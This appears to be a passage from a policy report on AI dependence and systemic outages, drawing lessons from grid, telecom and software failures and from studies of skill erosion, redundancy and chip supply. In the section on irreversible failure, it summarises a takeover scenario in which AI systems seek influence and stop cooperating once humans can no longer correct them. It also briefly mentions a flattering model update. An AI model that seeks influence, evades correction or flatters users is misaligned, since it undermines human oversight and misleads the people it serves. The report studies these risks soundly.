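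Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* describes how, during the Iberian power outage, traffic at four exchange points, where networks pass data to one another, fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes and then settled at levels normally seen overnight. The routers and data centres there were still running, but millions of people could not reach them. Fixed and mobile networks also failed in parts of Morocco, which had no similar power cut, according to Communications Daily's *Iberian Power Outage Shows How Interconnected Networks Are* (2025).

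To restore the grid, engineers started some power stations without outside electricity, joined up small working areas, and brought in power from France and Morocco. Several attempts inside Spain failed, so engineers powered those regions from their neighbours. Voice communications broke down at power stations and local grid companies, which slowed the work further. The main grid operators kept their own systems running. Portugal's grid was fully restored by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's main grid by about 4 a.m., and by 7 a.m. Spain had recovered 99.95 percent of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

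The panel recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't use public networks. Even an eight-hour battery would have run out before the repairs were finished.

### The Rogers outage

Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, had a nationwide outage on 8 July 2022 without a power cut. During the sixth of seven stages of a network upgrade, its engineers removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers. The extra information overwhelmed those routers within minutes. Mobile and fixed services both relied on them, so more than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day.

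Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk, but its assessment method lowered the rating after earlier stages went well. A later review for Canada's telecommunications regulator criticised this. The earlier stages had involved different changes, so their success was weak evidence that removing the filter would be safe.

Rogers engineers struggled to repair the equipment because they normally controlled it through the network that had failed. Many also used Rogers phones, so they could not easily talk to one another. The company had to send people to its sites and give some staff SIM cards from competitors. It took about 14 hours to find the cause.

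Many Rogers customers also could not call 911 because their phones stayed connected to Rogers' masts, which were still transmitting, instead of switching to a rival network that could have carried the call. Debit payments stopped across the country because Interac, which runs Canada's debit card system, depended on Rogers, so even shops that used another phone company could lose sales. Rogers gave its customers credits worth about C$150 million, which doesn't include what the outage cost shops and other businesses.

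Spain had a mobile outage similar to the Rogers one in May 2025, weeks after the blackout. A network update by Telefónica reportedly caused it, and the emergency number 112 stopped working in some regions, according to ITPro's *Telefónica resolves Spanish mobile network outage*.

### Ports, airlines and car factories

Three other failures began in office computers and software and then stopped the movement of goods or people.

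| | NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Malicious update to Ukrainian tax software | Faulty update to security software | Attack on the company's computer systems |
| Reach | 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals | About 8.5 million Windows machines | More than 5,000 British organisations |
| Recovery | About ten days to rebuild the main systems | Nearly all machines back within ten days | About five weeks before production began to restart |
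| Estimated cost | $250–300 million for Maersk | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | £1.9 billion in Britain |

NotPetya was malicious software that Western governments attributed to the Russian military. On 27 June 2017, attackers delivered it through an update to a program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. It then spread inside each company by exploiting a flaw in Windows and stealing passwords, and made infected computers unusable. It reached the shipping company Maersk, which was not the main target, through an office in Ukraine that used the program. Port staff could no longer look up what was in a container or where it should go, so lorries queued outside terminals even though the cranes still worked.

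After the NotPetya attack, Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It had lost nearly every copy of the data that controlled who could use its network. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that one copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack. The internet connection there was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to Britain by plane. Maersk paid some customers' extra costs, but an association of lorry operators near New York estimated that its industry had lost tens of millions of dollars without compensation. The US government estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

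The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was an accident. An update made the company's security software try to read 21 pieces of information when the program had supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing one crashed Windows, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that kept crashing could not easily download the correction. Technicians often had to start these machines in a special mode and delete a file, and machines with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key.

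Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1 percent of the world's Windows machines were affected. Many of the affected machines were in airlines, hospitals and banks, so the damage was far greater than that share suggests. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up. The insurance firm Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion covers only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft.

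Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its systems at the start of September 2025 to contain a cyberattack. A group of hackers claimed responsibility, but JLR did not explain at the time how the attackers had got in. Without the systems that ordered parts and tracked production, its factories stopped, and JLR began a phased restart only on 8 October.

Many of JLR's suppliers had working computers and undamaged machines but no orders. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that grades the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that JLR bore more than half of the attack's £1.9 billion cost, which leaves as much as £900 million for suppliers, dealers and others. The British government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion for JLR, but this helped suppliers only if the money reached them before they ran out of cash. A firm that made parts for another supplier might not have known how much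 of its income depended on JLR.

### Which features carry over to AI

These failures spread much faster than people could repair them. The cascade in Spain took seconds and the bad CrowdStrike update was available for little more than an hour, but the repairs needed technicians, working communications and access to the equipment. If *N* machines each need *m* hours of work and *k* technicians share the job equally, the repair takes at least

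*Nm* / *k* hours.

If a company has 10,000 crashed computers and each takes a technician 15 minutes to fix, repairing them takes 50 technicians 50 hours, even if everyone knows what to do from the start. It may take much longer if the computers are spread over hundreds of sites.

A faulty update to an AI model could spread as quickly as CrowdStrike's did, but it should often be easier to repair, because the provider can restore an earlier version without anyone visiting customers' sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Faults in models that companies run on their own computers would be more like the CrowdStrike case, where the faulty file was on customers' machines.

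Undoing what agents have already done with a faulty model could take much longer than fixing the model. Suppose a freight company's agent enters wrong customs codes for 20,000 shipments before anyone notices. At five minutes each, checking them would take an employee about 1,700 hours, and some containers may already be in the wrong country. An agent with access to many systems could also do damage in all of them, much as the NotPetya malware used stolen passwords to move through a company. Limiting what each agent may change would reduce both problems, and staged updates would reduce the number of customers who receive a fault at the same time.

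Rogers' difficulty could recur at a model provider whose engineers rely on its own model to find and fix faults. An outage would then take away one of their main tools for repairing it. A rival's model or a separate copy of their own would help if it ran in a different data centre.

The costs could also fall on companies that never bought an AI service. If a port uses a model to schedule lorries and the model fails, a haulier still has to pay its drivers while they wait. A haulier that did not know the port relied on the model could not have arranged a backup.

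## Fast automation, human fallback and the worst case

A port that loses its scheduling model can still move containers if its staff know how to plan the work themselves. If nobody knows how, the same fault does much more damage. Firms tend to lose this knowledge as they automate, often without anyone deciding that they should.

### Using AI and depending on it

Just over 21 percent of US businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. In the same government survey, the figure was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Earlier figures aren't comparable because, until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function (Federal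 Reserve, 2026).

Other ways of counting give higher numbers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees, because large firms are more likely to use it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent said they used generative AI for work.

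Large companies are also giving AI more freedom to act. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But most of this use is narrow. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12 percent of respondents from organisations of all sizes were scaling agents in IT, the most for any function, and 3 percent were doing so in manufacturing.

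None of these figures measures dependence. An architect who uses AI every day to write letters could go back to writing them herself, while a warehouse that uses it only to assign goods to shelves might be unable to find them without it. The direct test is to switch the AI off and measure how much work still gets done. Few firms have published such a test, but researchers have run similar ones on accountants, doctors and pilots.

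### How human fallback disappears

Suppose an insurer's 100 clerks handle 10,000 claims a day by hand. After adopting AI, it keeps 50 clerks and grows to 20,000 claims a day. The AI then fails, and the clerks, who are out of practice, work at 80 percent of their old speed. They finish 4,000 claims, or 20 percent of the day's work. In general,

share of work people can still do = staff kept × speed kept / growth in work,

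up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.5 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.2. Halving the staff, losing a fifth of their speed and doubling the business may each seem manageable, but together they remove four-fifths of the fallback. Hiring more clerks would take weeks, so it wouldn't help in a short outage.

Even the 20 percent is possible only if the clerks have current forms, a list of people to call and a way to read customers' records without the AI. If the insurer stopped updating its paper forms three years ago, the clerks may fill them in quickly and still produce invalid claims.

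Managers may not know how much speed their staff have lost. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT services firm that stopped using software for its fixed-asset accounts. The accountants had relied on the software for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) warn that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss. The 2018 study covers only one firm and ordinary software, but it is a rare case of a company removing automation.

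New employees may never acquire the skills. In a trial by researchers at Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, Scientific American reports. The engineers who had used the assistant did especially badly on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need most if the AI produced faulty code. The trial covered a single task, so it doesn't show how much engineers learn over years of working with AI.

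### What doctors and pilots lose

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

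The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI software came into use with those on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small.

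Something other than lost skill could have caused the fall, because the researchers did not assign patients at random to the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been overworked. The increase came mainly from a pause in Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture.

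Another result in the study supports this doubt. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the 28.4 percent they had managed without it a few months earlier. Lost skill doesn't easily explain why they did worse with help than before they had any. A change in patients or workload could explain both falls, although the fall on AI days was small enough to be due to chance.

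Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but dispute what it means. In a letter published under the study's own title, they argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

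Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. The less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either. The trial could have missed a decline in spotting smaller growths. Its doctors had also gone back to working without AI, while the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it and may have come to rely on having it again soon.

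The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline at one centre, though the research team included developers of the AI system. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skills only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy research is therefore a reason to test people without AI, but it is too weak to estimate how fast skills fade.

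Pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different systems turned off. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand. But without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a navigation error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. All 16 had learned the older method of navigation in training, but none had since practised it on regular flights to maintain the skill.

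The study had no comparison group of pilots who practised regularly, so it can't show how many of the errors automation caused. It does suggest that people may remember the physical steps of a job but lose track of what to do next. A bank clerk might still be able to type in a payment but no longer know which payments need a second check. Manual skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent practice predicted manual flying skill better than total experience.

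### Tight coupling

People also need time to take over when automation fails. The sociologist Charles Perrow examined this problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order, with little slack between them. A chemical plant is tightly coupled because a reaction continues while staff decide what to do, whereas a university is loosely coupled because a cancelled lecture can move to the following week.

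Perrow argued that serious accidents are most likely when tight coupling combines with complex interactions, in which parts affect one another in ways operators don't expect. Small faults then combine before anyone understands them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

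AI agents can couple the steps of ordinary office work more tightly, leaving less time to catch errors. Suppose a wrong price passes through five departments, and a person in each has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing it. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If one agent carries out all five steps in a minute, nobody gets a chance to notice. The agent may cause fewer errors overall, since people also make mistakes, but a larger share of its errors reach the customer.

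Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were less pessimistic than Perrow. They found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents. Those organisations trained constantly and kept extra people on duty, both expenses that firms often hope to cut by automating.

### A faulty update that lasts three days

An illustrative scenario shows how much human fallback matters. A model provider releases a faulty update, its customers notice at once and stop using the model, and the provider takes three days to repair it. The share of work that stops is

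loss = share of work that depends on the model × share of that work with no fallback.

| | 10% of dependent work has no fallback | 80% has no fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of work depends on the model | 2% | 16% |
| 70% of work depends on the model | 7% | 56% |

Wider use alone multiplies the loss by 3.5, while losing the human fallback alone multiplies it by 8. A country could therefore become much more vulnerable even if its adoption figures don't rise.

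The next table shows the lowest and highest losses as they spread through four sectors. All the numbers are invented, and for simplicity every sector has the same dependence.

| Sector | 2% of work stops | 56% of work stops |
|---|---|---|
| Finance: a bank checks 100,000 payments a day | 6,000 payments are waiting after three days; staff check the urgent ones first | 168,000 payments are waiting, and some customers can't pay their own bills |
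| Electricity: a grid operator forecasts demand and plans repairs | Planners use older forecasts and postpone a few repairs | Power stations still run, but too few planners remain; the operator pays for extra generation and has less margin for a fault |
| Communications: a phone company handles 200 network faults a day | 12 faults are unrepaired after three days | 336 faults are unrepaired, and some areas lose their backup connections |
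| Logistics: a port moves 5,000 containers a day | 300 containers are waiting | 8,400 containers are waiting, the yard is full and ships queue outside |

The larger loss lasts longer because the port still has to clear its backlog after the model is working again. If it can move 500 extra containers a day, it clears 300 in less than a day but needs 17 days to clear 8,400. With the larger backlog, a three-day fault disrupts the port for almost three weeks.

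Each sector can count on the others when only 2 percent of work stops. If 56 percent stops, the phone company's repair crews may lack parts that are stuck at the port, and the port's hauliers may be waiting for payments from the bank. These links could push the loss above 56 percent. The loss would also grow if customers took a day to notice the fault and few people were left who could recheck that day's decisions.

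Even so, the direct loss is limited. Losing 56 percent of output for three days would reduce the year's total by about 0.5 percent, and losing 2 percent for the same period would reduce it by less than 0.02 percent. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would reduce annual output by 5.3 percent. The 56 percent loss would have to last about five weeks to match that, so the worst case depends mainly on whether something prevents a repair.

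### Restarts that need the failed system

Like Rogers in 2022, Facebook had trouble repairing its network on 4 October 2021 because its repair tools depended on that network. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command to check the capacity of the links between its data centres, and the command took down all of those links. A tool that checks commands should have blocked it but had a bug.

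Facebook's address servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, then lost contact with the data centres. They were designed to treat this as a fault in their own connection and withdraw from the internet. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable, although the machines that ran them still worked.

The failure also disabled many of the internal tools engineers would have used to fix it, and the separate emergency network. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. After restoring the links, they brought services back gradually, because a sudden return of traffic and electricity demand could have caused new failures. The outage lasted about six hours. Facebook credited earlier drills for the smooth restart, but it had never rehearsed losing the whole network between its data centres.

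A circular dependence like this can also run through several companies. Suppose a model provider needs electricity, the grid operator needs a phone network to coordinate repairs, and the phone company needs the provider's model to find faults in its network. If all three stop, none can restart first. The circle breaks if one of them can start alone, as some power stations did after the Iberian blackout. The phone company could also break it if it still had engineers who could find faults by hand.

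### Could a failure become irreversible?

Some researchers think society could eventually become unable to recover. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a world that relies on automated systems for more and more of its work. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts a few of these systems. Their failures create conditions that other systems did not encounter in training, so those fail too. In his account, some systems have also learned to seek influence, and they stop cooperating once people are too weak to correct them.

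The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that smaller harms from AI could build up and weaken institutions until a moderate shock caused a collapse they could not reverse. Such a catastrophe would not have to begin with one very powerful AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to find and correct weaknesses. They also argue that governments should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, because nobody can predict every failure.

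The adoption figures give each side some support. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, according to Bengio and colleagues. But adoption rates probably remain below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that wide use can be shallow. The small share of organisations scaling agents in manufacturing fits their view, though the rise from 27 to 40 percent in one year among large companies fits it less well. Human fallback can also disappear in offices that nobody considers dangerous, such as those that process invoices for a hospital's suppliers.

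Past outages support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, at least for the present level of dependence. Facebook recovered within hours, as did the AI services that failed on 3 September 2026. The Iberian grid recovered within a day, and nearly all the machines hit by the CrowdStrike failure within ten days. If complex systems tended to collapse permanently after a large fault, at least some of these recoveries would probably have gone much worse.

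But these recoveries relied on help from outside the failed system. Spain drew power from France and Morocco, and technicians repaired the CrowdStrike machines by hand. If a fault hit every provider at once in an economy where few people could do the work manually, much less help would be available. The recoveries provide little evidence about that case, which has not happened yet.

Recovery could fail if essential supplies ran out first. A hospital with four days of generator fuel can get through a three-day failure, but not if fuel deliveries take another two days to restart. The resulting deaths would be a permanent loss even if the economy later recovered fully. Recovery could also fail if the damage slowed the repairs. Suppose 60 sites break down every day, and crews can repair 100 a day while fewer than 1,000 sites are down. Above that number the phones stop working, and crews can repair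 only 40 a day. If a fault stops 900 sites, crews can get them all working again in about three weeks, but if it stops 1,100, the number down grows by 20 a day until help arrives or few working sites remain.

An accidental fault in a model is unlikely to cross such a threshold by itself, because the provider can usually restore an older version while power stations, roads and factories remain intact. Destroyed equipment or a long loss of chip supply would be harder to reverse. An attack that continued during the repairs, whether people or AI systems directed it, would also be harder to reverse, because the attacker could see what engineers had restored and attack it again.

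## Ways to limit the damage

People can repair most failures if they still have working suppliers, spare parts and trained staff. The measures below protect different resources, so one that works well against an outage may do nothing about a wrong answer from an AI model or a closed chip foundry.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers have long hoped that variety would make failures independent. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same job, and a computer takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on a small fraction *p* of inputs, the majority fails on about 3*p*² of them. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million.

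The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted program.

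Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs failed independently, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Copying is an unlikely explanation, because all the shared faults the researchers had examined involved programs from both universities. Some students had made the same geometry mistake. To test whether three points lay on a straight line, they checked for an angle of 180 degrees but forgot that the angle could also be zero.

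Supporters of the method blamed the result on the students' informal way of working. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the students' programs failed less often than those in the critics' published experiments, and that a NASA-led team later reached the same conclusion with other programs. The critics also overstated Knight and Leveson's claim, which was that voting may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never helps.

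A better defence, from the computer scientist Les Hatton, is that voting can be worthwhile even when failures overlap. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that groups of three programs from the 1986 experiment failed about 19 times less often than single programs. If programs of the same average quality had failed independently, groups of three would have failed nearly 480 times less often. They also found that in data from another experiment the gain ranged from 2 to 64 times, and was generally smaller when the programs were more reliable. A company therefore can't assume that three ordinary programs will be more reliable than one on which it spends the whole budget.

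AI makes extra versions of a program much cheaper to write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, and 48 of the 69 programs the agents wrote passed the entrance tests.

| | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
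| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, majority of three | 37 | 131 |

Voting cut the AI programs' failures by about two-thirds, but much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged only 173 failures each. Many of these programs shared one mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. About 32 percent of the three-program groups failed at least once, and those groups averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on much the same inputs.

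*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved 24 percent of the possible gain. Rewording the request made little difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted numbers, where a backup would be most useful.

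No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair reached 97 percent, while the better model in that pair reached 98 percent alone. The tests did not include the largest models, and contest problems are tidier than business software, but the result supports finding the best model first and then checking whether a vote improves on it.

### What a second model provider buys

A second AI model provider can greatly reduce the downtime customers face. Suppose two providers are each down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent and customers can switch at once, both are down for only 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a data centre they share, the figure rises to about four and a half hours. That is still only about a tenth of the downtime with one provider, so a backup is worth having even if it isn't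 fully independent.

Comparing the outputs of two models can also reveal errors, provided there is something safe to do when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that compared two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 used two programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the flap system when they disagreed, because the crew could land safely without it. A bank could similarly hold a payment when two models disagree about it. This method can't detect an error when both models make the same mistake, and false alarms waste time and money by stopping good work.

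Switching also has to preserve what the customer was doing. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) cut off a provider in the middle of 750 conversations. When their software sent the whole conversation to the backup model, it recalled an earlier fact 99.2 percent of the time. When the software sent only the latest message, the model almost never did. Pandey and Singh work for a company that sells such software, and their comparison may make existing products look worse than they are. They call sending only the latest message standard practice, but they also describe LiteLLM as forwarding the identical request, which normally includes the whole conversation.

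If a hundred programs all retry a busy backup provider at fixed intervals, their requests can keep it over its limit indefinitely. Each program should wait longer after every failure, for example one second, then two, then four, with a random variation so that the requests don't arrive together. This spreads out demand but doesn't add capacity, so the remaining providers still need enough capacity for the customers who switch to them.

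Most of the running cost of a second provider is engineering time, because staff have to repeat their tests whenever either company changes its model. A software layer between the application and the models reduces that work, but the attacks on LiteLLM, one such layer, show that these layers can become a shared weakness.

### Backups close to home

A firm can also keep an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. The model keeps running if a provider goes offline or withdraws access, as long as the machines have power. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. An October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity skills alone at six to seven months.

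A four-month lag in capability matters little for many jobs. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, slightly above the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. A firm that was content with GPT-5 could probably manage with a local copy of Kimi during an outage. But an average score is a poor guide to performance on one firm's task, and a local model can make the same errors as the closed one. The firm also has to buy accelerators that may stand idle and fix any security flaws itself. It can spend less on hardware by using the local model only for urgent work.

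Simpler software is often an even cheaper backup. Shelby gives the example of a bank that replaces fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model. If the bank deletes the old rules, it can't monitor payments when the model fails, but if it keeps them up to date, it can continue with less accurate checks. The rules also fail differently from a language model because they weren't learned from the same text.

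Manual work gives the most protection from AI faults, but only while people can still do it. Shelby argues that a written fallback without staff, skills and regular practice is not a control. Practice reduces output. An office that switches its AI off on 12 of its 250 working days and completes half its usual work on those days loses 2.4 percent of its annual output. Rotating the exercise among small teams would reduce output less and still show how fast people can work without AI, but it would not test whether the whole office could cope at once.

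### Reaching fewer users before somebody notices

Staged release limits the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a small share of users first. Let *H* be the number of harmful answers per hour if every user had the update, *s* the share who have it, *c* the number of harmful answers before engineers notice, and τ the hours they need to withdraw it. The total is about

*c* + *sH*τ.

Suppose *H*, the number of harmful answers per hour when everyone has the update, is 10,000. Engineers notice the fault after 100 harmful answers, and withdrawing the update takes five hours. Releasing it to everyone produces about 50,100 harmful answers, while releasing it to 1 percent of users produces about 600. With the smaller release, engineers take an hour to notice the fault instead of 36 seconds, but the update produces only about 500 harmful answers during the withdrawal instead of 50,000.

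If CrowdStrike had offered its faulty update to only 1 percent of machines before withdrawing it, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for such updates.

A small trial of a model update misses faults that its users like, as OpenAI's did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and damage that takes months to appear. It can also miss a fault that affects only one industry. If everyone in the trial uses the model for conversation, nobody will discover that it now enters customs codes wrongly. Urgent security fixes need a faster release process.

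Automatic rollback shortens τ by restoring the earlier version when a measurement crosses a limit. Crashes are easy to measure. To detect wrong answers, Shelby suggests regularly testing the model on questions with known answers. If a model normally gets 5 percent of these questions wrong, it will usually miss between about 36 and 64 in a test of 1,000, and an alarm set at 71 would rarely sound by accident. A fault that doubled the error rate would almost certainly trigger the alarm. A fault that spoiled 0.8 percent of requests, as Claude's routing fault did at first, would add at most about eight errors and would usually go undetected.

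Rollback doesn't reverse what agents have already done, so firms also need limits on their actions. If an agent can make payments of up to *L* dollars without confirmation, at most *r* of them an hour, and a fault lasts *T* hours before somebody stops it, the loss cannot exceed

*LrT*.

If a firm limits an AI agent to 60 payments an hour of up to $1,000 each, and takes two hours to stop the agent when it fails, the most the firm can lose in payments is $120,000. The hourly limit is essential because a faulty agent could otherwise split one large payment into hundreds of small ones. Both limits also have to be in separate software that the agent can't change.

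Requiring a person to confirm larger payments lowers the risk further but slows the work that the firm wanted to automate. Reed and colleagues warn that people may begin to approve an AI's suggestions without judging them. A firm could test this by inserting a few obviously wrong requests and counting how many of them staff approve. Staff would probably check requests more carefully if they had to confirm only actions that are hard to undo.

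### Stockpiles and new chip plants

If a chip factory stops, software safeguards do little, but a stockpile gives its owner time. Stockpiling works best for parts that are small, cheap and slow to go out of date. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota asked suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, which helped it keep building cars in early 2021 while competitors stopped. The stock did not last through the shortage, and Toyota cut planned production for September 2021 by 40 percent.

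Stockpiling every kind of chip is expensive. A company that builds a million cars a year, each with 500 different chips at $2 apiece, would have to spend $500 million on six months' supply. It would recover most of that money as it used the chips, but couldn't spend it on anything else in the meantime. Stockpiling only the chips that have a single maker would cost far less, if the company knows which those are.

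Accelerators are poorly suited to stockpiling because they lose value as newer ones appear and, during a boom, could be earning money instead. Data centres would do better to stock the spare parts that keep installed machines running. If governments bought a reserve of chips during a shortage, they would take supply from the firms the reserve was meant to protect.

New plants can protect customers for longer than any stockpile. TSMC's three main projects outside Taiwan differ greatly:

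| Site | Production | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 4-nanometre chips, including Nvidia's AI processors | In October 2025, Nvidia's chips still went to Taiwan for packaging |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 12- to 28-nanometre chips; about 20,000 wafers a month in mid-2026, against a planned 55,000 | Makes no chips on advanced nodes and is in an earthquake zone |
| Dresden, Germany | Planned 12- to 28-nanometre production, at 40,000 wafers a month, to begin in 2027 | No advanced nodes |

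Only the chip plants in Arizona could replace any of the processors that AI needs. The Japanese and German plants are more useful to car makers. The packaging company Amkor is building a plant in Arizona but doesn't plan to begin production until 2028.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more than chips from Taiwan. That need not raise the price of an accelerator much. If the processor accounted for a tenth of the accelerator's cost, a 20 percent premium would add 2 percent to the total. The larger cost is building factories that may run below capacity when demand falls.

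TSMC built plants abroad, but its share of foundry revenue also rose, from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 72.5 percent in mid-2026, so dependence on Taiwan could stay the same. For example, if the share of TSMC's revenue from chips made in Taiwan fell from 95 to 85 percent over that period, its Taiwanese plants would go from 61.2 to 61.6 percent of world foundry revenue.

Dispersal still helps in an emergency, because the number of chips made outside Taiwan can grow even if their share of the total doesn't. A government could reserve Arizona's chips for hospitals and power grids, for example. But a cyberattack on TSMC's shared systems, or a faulty change to a process that it copies from one site to another, could affect several of its plants at once. Only more production at Samsung, Intel or another rival would reduce that risk, and moving a chip to a rival requires a long redesign.

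### What governments can require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including against deliberate attack, assess and reduce the risks they could create across the Union, protect them from cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, as Shelby notes. These duties could expose a dangerous weakness in a model before many businesses adopt the model.

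They do much less about outages. The Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident when it is both serious and irreversible, so a day-long AI outage at a phone company might not qualify. Shelby distinguishes more broadly between a trustworthy system and a resilient service. A model can be accurate, fair and well documented while the business that depends on it cannot continue without it.

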